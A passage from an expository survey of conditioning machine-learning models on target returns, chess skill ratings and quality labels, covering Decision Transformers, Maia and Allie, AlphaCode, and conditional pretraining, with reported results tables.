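If no recorded episode collected a return *R* from some state, the data do not determine what the model should do when asked for *R* there, so the network extrapolates from other targets. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the obtained return follows the target closely up to about the highest return in the data and then drops sharply. How badly a model fails depends on the quality of the data and the kind of network. A very high target can therefore produce worse play than a moderate one, although in Seaquest asking for more than the data contained seemed to help.

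A target can also leave the range of the data partway through an episode. Suppose an agent is given a target return of 90 but collects only 10 in an unlucky first half. Its target for the rest of the episode is now 80, even if no recorded episode earned more than 50 from such a position.

Multi-Game Decision Transformers avoid this because they choose a new target at every step. To favour high returns, Lee and colleagues treat "expert" as a hidden property of the behaviour, which becomes more probable as the return rises. By Bayes' rule, they then draw the target from

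p(R | history, expert) ∝ p(R | history) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the model's own forecast, and κ, set to 10, controls how strongly the second factor favours high returns. *R_low* and *R_high* are the ends of the range, −20 and 100 in the experiments. After a bad start the forecast falls, and so does the target. The model scored higher than a cloning model of the same design in 31 of 41 games. The main comparisons used one training run per model because training took so long, so they do not show how much the results would vary between runs. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) revisits how to set the target in such models.

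Inferring the target does not remove the luck problem. In the invented gamble, with equal numbers of A and B in the data and κ at 10, the formula gives a target of 10 more than 99% of the time, so the model nearly always chooses B. Lowering κ helps only by bringing the model back towards cloning, and no positive value makes it choose A much more than half the time. The method worked well on Atari games partly because high returns in those games rarely come from luck.

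### Joining good parts of different episodes

Sometimes the data contain every step of a good route but no episode that follows it from start to finish. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, episodes that start at X make a random first move. Half of them reach a junction, where they always take the wrong turn and earn nothing. Other episodes start at Y, reach the same junction, take the correct turn and earn 1. An agent starting at X should go to the junction and take the correct turn.

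A value-based method learns from the Y episodes that the junction is worth 1, so it learns to go there from X. A return-conditioned model cannot do this because no episode starting at X earned 1. With a target of 0, it goes to the junction half the time and then takes the wrong turn. Raising the target to 1 at the junction would help a model that receives only its current position, though it would still reach the junction only half the time. But a Decision Transformer also receives the episode's starting position, and no recorded episode that started at X earned 1.

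The model in Chen and colleagues' experiment found short paths by combining parts of different random walks. But it used its own predictions to set a new target at every point, and random walks from each point had sometimes reached the goal by a short route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested less favourable data with the simulated dot. In an easy version, all the episodes from the starting area moved towards a region from which other episodes had reached the goal. A simple return-conditioned network did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added episodes that went the wrong way from the start, the simple network failed too. They conclude that in the easy version it had just followed the usual behaviour until it reached a place where conditioning on the target was useful.

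*Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez, 2022) addresses this by first training a value function, then using its estimates to relabel the returns-to-go in the data. In the example, an episode that moved from X to the junction could then be labelled 1 at its first step, despite the wrong turn that followed. However, the labels inherit any errors in the value function, and one of the main attractions of return conditioning was that it avoided the instability of value-based training.

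*Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) estimates the highest return still reachable and shortens the model's input history when the earlier steps were poor. Without the record of starting at X, the model should be less likely to predict the wrong turn. This helps once the agent has reached the junction, but shortening the history does not by itself lead the agent there.

### Failures that remain

Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DT-JEPA*, question whether a return describes the desired behaviour well, since very different futures can have similar returns. They instead condition the model on a predicted summary of the coming states and actions. Their first stage of training uses no rewards, so it cannot teach the model which futures are better. The model learns this later, when a value function guides further training on new experience. They report better results than earlier Decision Transformers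 on D4RL, but its robot tasks are mostly deterministic, so these results provide little evidence about how the method handles luck.

None of these remedies fixes every failure. Yang and colleagues' method handles chance but, as they acknowledge, does not join parts of different episodes. Lee and colleagues' method keeps the target plausible but still favours lucky wins. Relabelling can supply a missing target where other episodes show what a state is worth, but it relies on the value-based learning that return conditioning was meant to replace. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider the gap between the two approaches fundamental, because return conditioning by itself needs high-return episodes to imitate, while methods based on a value function can learn a good policy without them.

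The luck problem is easier to avoid when the data record who was acting. ESPER has to infer which episodes show the same behaviour before it can average their returns. Chess databases name the players, and a player's Elo rating combines the results of many games, so one lucky win has little effect on it.

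## Skill ratings as an input: evidence from chess

In the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A 200-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to about 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to about 91%. After each game, a player who did better than predicted gains points and the opponent loses some. Ratings run from roughly 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best professionals, although the scale differs somewhat between websites and federations.

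The quality of chess moves is easy to measure. Engines such as Stockfish play far better than any person and can estimate how much each move helps or harms a position. The chess website Lichess publishes billions of games with both players' ratings, so researchers have plenty of examples at most levels. They can also give a model the same position several times and change only the rating. Any consistent difference in the moves must come from the rating, because the position and the model's weights are the same.

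However, a rating describes a player rather than individual moves. Beginners and masters will both recapture a queen, so the model still has to learn in which positions players with different ratings move differently.

### How the rating enters the network

The original Maia (2020) consisted of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in one rating band, so choosing a skill level meant choosing a network. Maia-2 (2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. It sorts the ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each category.

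Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, explain how these vectors take effect. The first part of Maia-2 converts the board into a set of features without using any information about the players. Two transformer blocks then combine the features using attention, in which each feature has a query that determines which other features it draws on. The network adds the rating vectors to these queries, so the same features can interact differently for a player rated 1200 than for one rated 1800.

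One drawback of separate categories is that nothing in the input shows that 1500 lies between 1400 and 1600. Finer categories would make this worse, since each would have fewer games to learn from. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, avoid the problem in their program Allie, which treats a game as a sentence made of moves. Each game starts with two tokens that represent the players' ratings. Allie learns one vector for a weak player, rated 500, and one for a strong player, rated 3000, and mixes them to represent a player with rating *k*:

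e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

Allie represents a rating of 1500 as 60% of the weak vector and 40% of the strong one. A rating of 1505 gets almost the same mixture, so it doesn't matter that few games involve that exact rating. Allie learned from 91 million fast games played in 2022. Zhang and colleagues sampled these so that each 100-point band had roughly the same number of games, because weaker players would otherwise have dominated the data.

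*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of mixture in Maia-3, with the ends of the scale at 0 and 5000. Users can therefore ask for a player rated 4000, although no such person exists. The network then has to extrapolate, as a model does when given a target return higher than any in its training data.

Monroe and colleagues compared these systems on 884,049 positions from games between people, measuring how often each system's most probable move was the one the person played.

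| System | How it receives the rating | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Choice of nine networks | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 11 categories | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | Mixture of two vectors | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, largest version | Mixture of two vectors | 57.1% |

The mixture may explain little of the improvement, because the systems differ in many other ways. For example, Maia and Maia-2 take only the current position as input, while Allie and Maia-3 also take earlier moves. No system could predict close to 100% of moves, since people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

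### Allie against human opponents

A model that predicts half of a player's moves may still not play at that player's level, since a few bad errors can lose a game. Zhang and colleagues therefore put Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 fast games against the original Maia and several versions of Allie. Most versions of Allie took the opponent's rating as the level to imitate, so a perfectly calibrated one would have scored 50% against everyone.

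Zhang and colleagues grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands. They estimated the program's performance rating from the scores in each band and compared it with the opponents' average rating.

| Version | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, network closest to the opponent | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
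| Allie, sampled moves | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie set to 2500, most probable move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with standard search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

The rating input had a very large effect. With the same weights and no search, Allie performed at a rating of 1134 against the weaker opponents and 2136 against the stronger ones. A player rated 1,000 points above an opponent should score more than 99%. The exact difference is uncertain because the two estimates come from games against different people, but it is far too large for the change of opponents to explain.

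The requested rating had risen by 1,400 points, though, so Allie's strength didn't fully keep up with it. Allie roughly matched opponents rated up to about 2100 but fell behind stronger ones, scoring only 11.1% against players above 2400. One reason is that this version sampled its moves, so it sometimes played bad moves to which the network gave a low probability. The version that always played the most probable move avoided this, but it still lost 75% of its games against players above 2400.

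A likely reason for the remaining shortfall is that strong players work through possible moves and replies before choosing, while Allie without search has to approximate the result of that calculation in a single pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues added Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out promising lines of play, evaluates the resulting positions, and spends more effort on the better lines. Allie supplied the candidate moves and, because it had also learned to predict who would win, the evaluations.

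Allie had also learned to predict how long a person would think about each move. The adaptive search used this prediction to decide how many lines to try, averaging 50 per move. This search reduced the average gap to 49 points and raised performance against 2500-rated players to 2528. A standard search with the same total computation reached 2318, so performance depended on how the computation was divided among moves.

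Search added about 390 points with the same weights and requested rating, so the gain came from the extra computation. Requesting a grandmaster's rating was not enough by itself to make the model calculate like a grandmaster. Search also made Allie a little too strong at the lower end, where it performed at 1196 against 1100-rated players. Its play remained about as humanlike, matching 55.9% of people's moves compared with 55.7% without search.

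### Ratings and requests in words

Language models can receive a rating as text, for instance in the header of a game record. Feng and colleagues trained ChessGPT in 2023 on games, books and commentary. It could take such a header as input, but its moves barely changed with the stated rating.

Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, got a clearer response by adapting a strong chess network to follow descriptions. They froze the weights of a network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, and added a language model to read the prompt and a second branch that turns the prompt into corrections to each layer of the chess network. The corrections start at zero, so the system begins as a strong player. It then learns from human games, each paired with a prompt that might mention the players' ratings, their titles or the opening.

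In sample positions from different stages of the game, the probabilities of the five most likely moves changed fairly smoothly with the rating in the prompt. But when the prompt gave a rating far below 600, the moves regained some of the engine's original strength instead of getting even weaker. The training data contained no ratings below 600, the lowest that Lichess then allowed. Siu and Istead suggest that the frozen engine has more influence where the system has seen few weak players.

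Siu and Istead also found that small changes in the wording of a prompt could noticeably change the moves. On prompts with varied wording, UniMaia predicted 55.9% of human moves, compared with 53.9% for Allie, which received its usual rating input. With ratings in a fixed form, Allie did slightly better, predicting 56.4% to UniMaia's 55.5%. Siu and Istead did not have UniMaia play full games, so these results do not show how many Elo points a change of prompt adds or removes.

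Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, measured playing strength and found that a model can follow detailed instructions about style while ignoring requests about skill. He trained a chess model on games in which both players were rated at least 1800, then on tens of millions of descriptions of how one side had played, such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". When a prompt asked the model to castle queenside and attack, 97% of its castling was queenside.

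With no prompt, the model played at about 1794 against a weakened version of Stockfish. Telling it to "play like an 800 rated player" or to play badly on purpose made no measurable difference. The training data never paired weak play with a description, so the model had no examples to teach it what these requests meant. A prompt to bring the queen out early and push random pawns lowered its strength to 1637, and one to move instantly and ignore every threat lowered it to 1605. With 200 to 300 games per prompt, the margin of error was about 50 points at most, so these drops are clear. The model could play worse when a prompt described behaviour it could connect with its training data, which "800" did not.

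### Skill inferred from the moves

A chess model can also estimate players' skill without being given their ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models to predict the next character in the text of 16 million Lichess games, which contained only the moves.

Karvonen then trained probes to tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, using the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. For the larger, 16-layer model, the best probe was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on an untrained network of the same design was right 69.3% of the time, so some of the information was easy to extract from the moves without training the network. The difference suggests that the model learned to estimate skill because this helped it predict moves.

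To test whether the model's skill estimate affected its play, he averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players to get a skill vector. Adding this vector to the activations during a game should make the model behave as though the player were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. This method changes the model's internal state instead of its input, so it is not conditioning in the strict sense. But it tests the estimate that conditioning through earlier moves would depend on.

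The models played 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish in each setting. A draw counts as half a win.

| Model and starting position | Unaltered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

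In games from the standard starting position, adding the vector improved the larger model's play by the equivalent of about 23 points under the Elo formula, while subtracting it weakened play by about 490.

Karvonen's explanation is that the model had little room to improve. The average player in its training data had a rating of 1690. He puts Stockfish's lowest level at about 1300, and the model's score of 69.6% against it corresponds to about 1440. If those last two figures are roughly right, the model was already weaker than the average player it was imitating. Its own ability limited its play, so a higher estimate of the player's skill could add little. A lower estimate could still weaken its play, because a model can always imitate someone worse.

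Starting games with 20 random moves reverses part of this pattern. Such moves look like those of very weak players, and Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games that began this way as low-skill. The unaltered model appears to have continued to play weakly, scoring 16.7%. Adding the vector raised its score 2.6-fold to 43.2%, a gain of about 230 Elo points. The effect was much larger here because the model had been playing below its ability, and the vector corrected its estimate of the player's skill. A full return to 69.6% would be unlikely, since some of the random positions must have been bad ones to play from.

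The size of the asymmetry is still uncertain. Karvonen chose the best settings separately for each direction. In the larger model, he added the vector in layers 11 to 15 but subtracted it in layers 1 to 15, so the subtraction interfered with much more of the network. Almost any large disturbance will make a chess model play worse. Over 98% of the moves remained legal, which rules out a complete breakdown, but the model's representation of the game could still have been partly damaged. The improvement on random boards is therefore stronger evidence than the collapse on standard ones that the vector represents skill.

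### What the network encodes at a low rating

A model that plays like a weak player may encode less about the board, or it may encode just as much and use it differently. Jiao and colleagues tried to find out which is true of Maia-2. From Lichess games, they selected about 1.15 million positions in which raising the rating changed the model's preferred move from a worse one to the engine's best move, and the preference did not change back at higher ratings. They also required the move at the lowest rating to be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Giving away a pawn in an even position lowers it by roughly that much.

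They then defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Most concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others include forks, in which one piece attacks two more valuable ones, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king. For each concept and rating, they trained a probe to detect the concept from the network's activations. Average accuracy was about 96%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it hardly varied with the rating.

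Probes trained at one rating also worked at others. Those trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network evidently still encoded the concepts when given a low rating, and the encoding had changed only slightly.

This stability comes partly from Maia-2's design. The network computes its first board features before it receives the rating, and the later blocks add to these features without replacing them. Information about which pieces attack which squares can therefore reach the end of the network whatever the rating. Accurate probes show that this information is present, but not that the network could use it to choose a move.

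Jiao and colleagues tested this with a second experiment. They retrained only the network's last layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible move. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts, always rewarding the engine's best move, whatever the rating. As an alternative, they changed the activations by strengthening internal features that correlate with the relevant concept. The table shows how often the model chose the best move in positions it had not been trained on.

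| Requested rating | Unaltered | Features strengthened | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining nearly closed the gap between low and high ratings. Strengthening randomly chosen features raised accuracy at the lowest ratings only to 16.3%, compared with 42.7% for the relevant features, so the larger gain depended on which features were strengthened.

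The first column depends on how Jiao and colleagues selected the positions. They kept only those in which the model blunders at its lowest setting and finds the best move at its highest, so its accuracy at these two settings is 0% and 100% by design. The 14.4% does not measure how often Maia-2 finds good moves in general when imitating weak players, since it would find many easy ones. The selection also excludes positions in which the model fails even at the highest rating, where it may really lack the knowledge.

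The selection also means that raising the rating was enough, without retraining, to show that Maia-2 could find these moves. The retraining adds evidence that the network's state at a low rating contains enough information to pick out the best move.

But the retrained layer may have added some knowledge of its own, since it holds 8.2% of the network's parameters, enough to learn a good deal. Jiao and colleagues also trained and tested the layers only on positions in which the best move deals with the chosen concept. A layer trained on positions with a threatened piece on a certain square could learn that the answer is usually to move or defend that piece. The original network had no such hint. When they applied the layers to positions involving other concepts, the results were on average worse than the unaltered model's at every level except the lowest. They take this as a sign that each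 layer had learned to use one concept, rather than to play better in general. The layers could also have done worse because they had learned to favor the kind of move that was usually best in their training positions.

A further test makes it less likely that the layer supplied everything. Jiao and colleagues retrained it using only activations from the highest rating and then applied it at the lowest, where it chose the best move 80.0% of the time. This training could not have taught it special corrections for low-rating activations. To choose the exact move, it must also have relied on details of the position still present in those activations. The evidence therefore supports their main conclusion for simple facts about the current board, although 82.8% probably overstates how much the network could have done without information about which concept mattered.

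They acknowledge that their concepts also leave out planning several moves ahead. Allie's results suggest that such planning is an important part of the difference between strong and very strong players.

### Where in the network the rating acts

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied which parts of Maia-3 contribute to a move as the rating rises. He used a version with eight layers, each containing 16 attention heads, units that each combine information from across the board. He removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed, repeating this at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100.

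To summarise the results, he calculated the average layer, weighting each head by the size of its effect. Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 2 and those in layer 6 a total effect of 1. The average is then (2 × 2 + 6 × 1) / 3, or about 3.3. If the effect of layer 6 doubles, the average rises to 4, even though layer 2's effect is unchanged.

Litman first examined forks that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where the fork was the model's first choice at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It increased at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces.

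The computation behind the scores of bad moves also moved deeper at higher ratings. For blunders that gave away a piece, the shift was 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though these moves became less probable. This rules out the idea that depth simply reflects the model's growing confidence in a move. It also means that deeper computation is not in itself a sign of better play.

Litman then looked at individual heads. One head in an early layer, which seems to pick out valuable pieces, had about the same effect on forks at every rating. Two heads in later layers became four to eight times as influential for knight forks as the rating rose, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect at 2500. One of these two appears to connect a valuable piece with squares from which a knight could fork it. The higher rating seems to add specialised computation to a basic process that changes little.

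He compares the shift to a finding that human experts plan further ahead than beginners, but layers in a network are different from moves in a plan, and his results give little support for the comparison. If deeper computation meant looking further ahead, puzzles with longer solutions should show a larger shift, but the shift was similar for checkmates in one, two and three moves. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from one size of Maia-3, although he reports that early tests on two other sizes point the same way.

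Litman finds that the rating changes the network's computation, while Jiao and colleagues find that their probe results hardly change with it. These findings are compatible because the probes test whether facts about the current board can be read from the activations, while removing a head tests whether that head affects the score of a move. A network can keep the same facts available at every rating while using more of its later heads to act on them at higher ratings. The steady contribution of Litman's early head fits this account well.

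A low rating could still remove some knowledge. The concepts that Jiao and colleagues tested include forks already on the board, but not squares from which a piece could fork on the next move. If Litman's later heads find those squares, the network may do less to find them at a low rating, and the existing probes would not detect the difference. Such a loss need not change the choice of move, since the model preferred Litman's forks even at a rating of 700.

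The studies also cover different ranges. Depending on the piece, about half or more of the shift Litman found occurred between 700 and 1100, but Maia-2 puts all ratings below 1100 into a single category. Probing Maia-3 for possible forks at each rating would show whether the network computes this information but doesn't use it when simulating its weakest players, or doesn't compute it for them at all.

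## Quality labels attached to training data

Chess websites rate every player, but most text and code comes with no measure of its author's ability. Developers who want to condition a language model on quality therefore need another measure, such as whether a program passes tests, how a classifier scores a sentence, or which website a page came from. They tag each training example with the result, train on both good and bad examples, and put the good tag in the input when they use the model.

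The method grew out of a more general way to control what a model writes. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues trained a language model on text with a "control code" in front of each passage. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text *x* given its code *c*, instead of the p(x) that an ordinary language model learns. According to *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), it had 1.6 billion parameters and about 50 codes. The codes came from existing divisions in the data. For example, *BOLD* (2021) traces the Wikipedia code to English Wikipedia and the Opinion code to a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views.

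These codes select a kind of text rather than a level of ability. The code for reviews can be followed by a rating, but that rating records how much the reviewer liked the product. *Plug and Play Language Models* therefore used a high rating to get positive reviews and a low one to get negative reviews. A negative review can be as well written as a positive one, so conditioning on quality requires a tag that varies with how good the example itself is.

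### Labelling bad examples or deleting them

Deleting bad examples before training is a simpler way than labelling to stop a model from imitating them. With unlimited data and a model that fits it exactly, deleting and labelling would give the same result, because p(x | good) is the distribution of the good examples. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from limited data or imperfect learning.

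As with the mediocre Breakout games, a model that sees labelled bad examples can learn what they have in common with good ones. A program that fails because its loop stops one step early still shows how to read the input and which functions are available. Next to a similar program that works, it may also show which details matter. However, the model uses part of its capacity to predict bad work, and any bad work mislabelled as good teaches it to produce similar work under the good tag.

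When a model trained with quality labels outperforms one trained without them, the labels may have made training more effective, or prompting with the high-quality label may just select the better part of what both models learned. Running the labelled model with and without that label can separate these effects, but most of the experiments described here measure only their combined size.

### Correct solutions and fast programs

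Code is convenient for trying the method because tests can supply the labels. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that enters programming contests. DeepMind first trained a model on code from GitHub, then fine-tuned it on 13,328 contest problems, which had an average of about 920 human submissions each. Only about 36% were correct, so deleting the failures would have removed nearly two thirds of the submissions.

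Li and colleagues added a few lines above each problem description. One line stated whether the submission was correct, and the others gave its programming language, the problem's difficulty rating and its topics. When the model wrote new programs, they always gave it the line for a correct solution. The difficulty rating runs from 800 for the easiest problems to 3500 for the hardest, and it describes the problem, not the skill of the person solving it. Contestants can't see the rating during a contest, so Li and colleagues drew a rating and topics at random for each attempt. They wanted the attempts to vary because the system generates up to a million programs per problem, discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement, and submits at most ten of the rest.

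To find out what each part contributed, they added the parts one at a time to a model with about 1 billion parameters. The table shows what share of 117 validation problems the model solved with ten submissions, for different numbers of generated programs.

| Information above the problem | 1,000 programs | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings, topics or correctness label | 7.7% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
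| Ratings and topics added | 6.8% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Correctness label added as well | 10.6% | 16.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |

Random ratings and topics slightly lowered the score at 1,000 programs. They may have raised it a little at larger numbers, but the confidence intervals there overlap. The correctness label raised the score from 6.8% to 10.6% at 1,000 programs, but by only 0.8 percentage points at a million, which is within the margin of error. The label seems to have improved the model's typical attempt much more than its best one, as one would expect if it made good programs more frequent without making new ones possible. A long enough search would then find the same programs with or without the label.

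However, the last row does not isolate the label's effect, because in the same step Li and colleagues also trained the model to predict whether each submission was correct. That second task may have improved the model by itself.

Speed, unlike correctness, is a matter of degree, so Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) used a ten-point scale in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*. Their training data contain about 78,000 pairs of C++ programs, each pairing a contestant's solution to a problem with a later version that ran at least 10% faster. The model receives the slower program and learns to write the faster one. Some of these improvements are much larger than others, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers therefore tagged each faster program by how its speed compared with that of all the solutions to the same problem. The fastest tenth of solutions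 get 10/10, the next tenth get 9/10, and so on. When using the model, they always asked for 10/10.

They tested it on 978 slow programs from 41 new problems and timed the results on a simulated processor, because timings on real machines vary too much. Speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, and an incorrect or slower program counts as 1. The table gives results for CodeLlama 13B, an openly available code model.

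| Fine-tuning data | Correct, one attempt | Correct and at least 10% faster, one attempt | Average speedup, one attempt | Average speedup, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, no tags | 55.4% | 12.8% | 1.52 | 2.71 |
| 4,085 best pairs, no tags | 70.6% | 11.6% | 1.43 | 3.43 |
| All pairs, with tags | 38.6% | 32.0% | 2.95 | 5.65 |

The tags raised the average speedup for the best of eight attempts from 2.71 to 5.65. The human programmers averaged 3.66, and the same model before fine-tuning averaged 1.03 when a prompt asked it to make the program faster. Training on just the 4,085 best pairs also helped, but less than labelling all the pairs. This comparison is imperfect because the smaller set also limited how many pairs could come from one problem.

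However, the tags reduced the share of single attempts that were correct from 55.4% to 38.6%. Among the correct programs, the share that were at least 10% faster rose from 23% to 83%. The 10/10 tag probably led the model to attempt bigger changes, such as a different algorithm, which it often got wrong. The model had not learned to associate the tag with faulty code, since all the programs in the training pairs had passed their tests. The tag is useful to someone who can test eight versions and keep the fastest, but not to someone who has to use the first answer unchecked.

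Both models were trained on the same pairs, and the tagged one was worse at writing correct programs, so most of the speedup probably came from asking for 10/10 rather than from better learning. Changing the model had about as large an effect as adding the tags. When Shypula and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the 4,085 best pairs without tags, it reached a speedup of 6.74, compared with 3.43 for CodeLlama.

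### Marking each sentence as good or bad

AlphaCode and CodeLlama received their labels during fine-tuning, after they had learned from a lot of unlabelled code. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used labels from the start of pretraining. Its models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and learned from 3.3 billion tokens of general text or Python code.

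"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" covers three tasks, each with an automatic scorer that judged every sentence or line. The first scorer estimated how offensive a sentence was, the second counted personal details such as email addresses, and the third counted breaches of PEP8, the style guide for Python. In conditional training, a "good" or "bad" marker comes before each sentence or line. This worked much better than giving each document a single label. To generate text, the researchers began with the good marker and prevented the model from producing the bad one.

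Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary training and with filtering, which removed the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest to keep the number of tokens the same. They also tried penalising the model for predicting bad passages, and giving good passages more weight. Across the three tasks, conditional training offered the best compromise between cleaner output and general ability. Compared with ordinary training, it cut the average toxicity score of the generated text by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The same classifier labelled the training text and scored the output, so part of this gain may reflect how well the model learned the classifier's standards.

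The models did not become better in general. Korbak and colleagues trained them further on eight tests of language understanding. Models from the toxicity experiment averaged 72.1 after ordinary training, 71.4 after conditional training and 71.0 after filtering, differences about as large as the variation between runs. The cleaner output therefore probably came almost entirely from supplying the good marker.

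The marker is only one part of the input, and the rest of the prompt can counteract its effect. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for prompts that would provoke offensive replies. The worst prompts it found for the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. The search was still finding more effective prompts when it ended after ten rounds.

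The Python task comes closest to a test of skill, although PEP8 mostly concerns matters like spacing and line length. A line counted as good only if it had no breaches. Conditional training produced tidier code than ordinary training, and filtering produced the tidiest. Korbak and colleagues also tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, allowing 10 or 100 attempts at each. The conditional model, when asked for tidy lines, solved fewer problems than the ordinary one. At 100 attempts, only filtering matched ordinary training.

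Part of this shortfall may come from the test setup. In training, nearly every line had a marker before it, but on HumanEval the model received the "good" marker once at the start and could not produce another. Its program therefore looked unlike anything labelled "good" in training, which could have made it perform worse regardless of what the label meant.

Labels also worked better when used throughout training. On the personal-details task, the score was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. But labels need not cover all the data. Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers of PaLM 2, a large Google model, got good results on toxicity by labeling only a fraction of its training text.

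*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) cites two methods that condition on feedback during post-training, Quark (2022) and Chain of Hindsight (2024). Both train a model on text together with a measure of its quality, so that prompting with a high score produces text that people prefer.

### Web addresses as labels

Scoring every sentence takes extra computation, but most web text already comes with an address that gives some indication of its quality. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. They put the source site's address at the start of each document for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. They trained a second model on the same amount of text with no addresses.

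They then tested both models on ten sets of questions, with five worked examples in each prompt. They ran the tests once with no address and once with an invented address that suited the subject, such as a made-up quiz site for factual questions. They did not try several addresses and keep the best. The table shows the average scores.

| Training | No address in the prompt | Invented address in the prompt |
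|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| With addresses | 56.7 | 57.2 |

Better training accounted for 1.0 point of the 1.5-point gain, and the address in the prompt accounted for the other 0.5. The same addresses had little effect on the ordinary model, so the prompt worked mainly because training had made addresses informative.

A gain of one point is small, but the ordinary model needed 50% more training data to match it. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. When they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary model's training on different data, the average score varied by about 0.1, although full training runs might differ by more. They found gains of 0.2 to 1.0 points across four model sizes and 0.8 to 1.1 points on three collections of web text. Deleting the lower-quality 30% of documents raised the score only to 56.0, but this comparison puts deletion at somewhat of a disadvantage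 because the collection had already been through the same quality filter.

The training gain did not depend on what the addresses meant. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the model still scored 56.7, apparently because the strings still showed which documents came from the same place. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful groups of documents, or that grouping may help it organise what it learns without any judgement of quality. The gain from the prompt does depend on meaningful addresses, because a user could not invent a random string that the model would associate with a good quiz site.

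The web address had a larger effect when the prompt contained no worked examples. Gao and colleagues took the model trained with addresses and tested it on four of the question sets, using the real addresses of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
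| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 | 54.0 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

The same model therefore scored about five points higher on average when given the trivia site's address than when given the message board's, and 7.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA. With five worked examples and no address, it averaged 58.7 on these four sets, so the trivia site's address alone gave most of the benefit of the examples. Adding an invented address to the examples raised that average by only 0.2. This suggests that the examples and the address give the model much the same information, perhaps just that a short correct answer will follow a question. If so, the address may have helped more by identifying the type of document than by implying a knowledgeable author.

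The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues did not study how the labels interact with post-training. It remains unclear how much a web address in the prompt would change the answers of an assistant whose post-training already favours correct ones.

### When labels do harm

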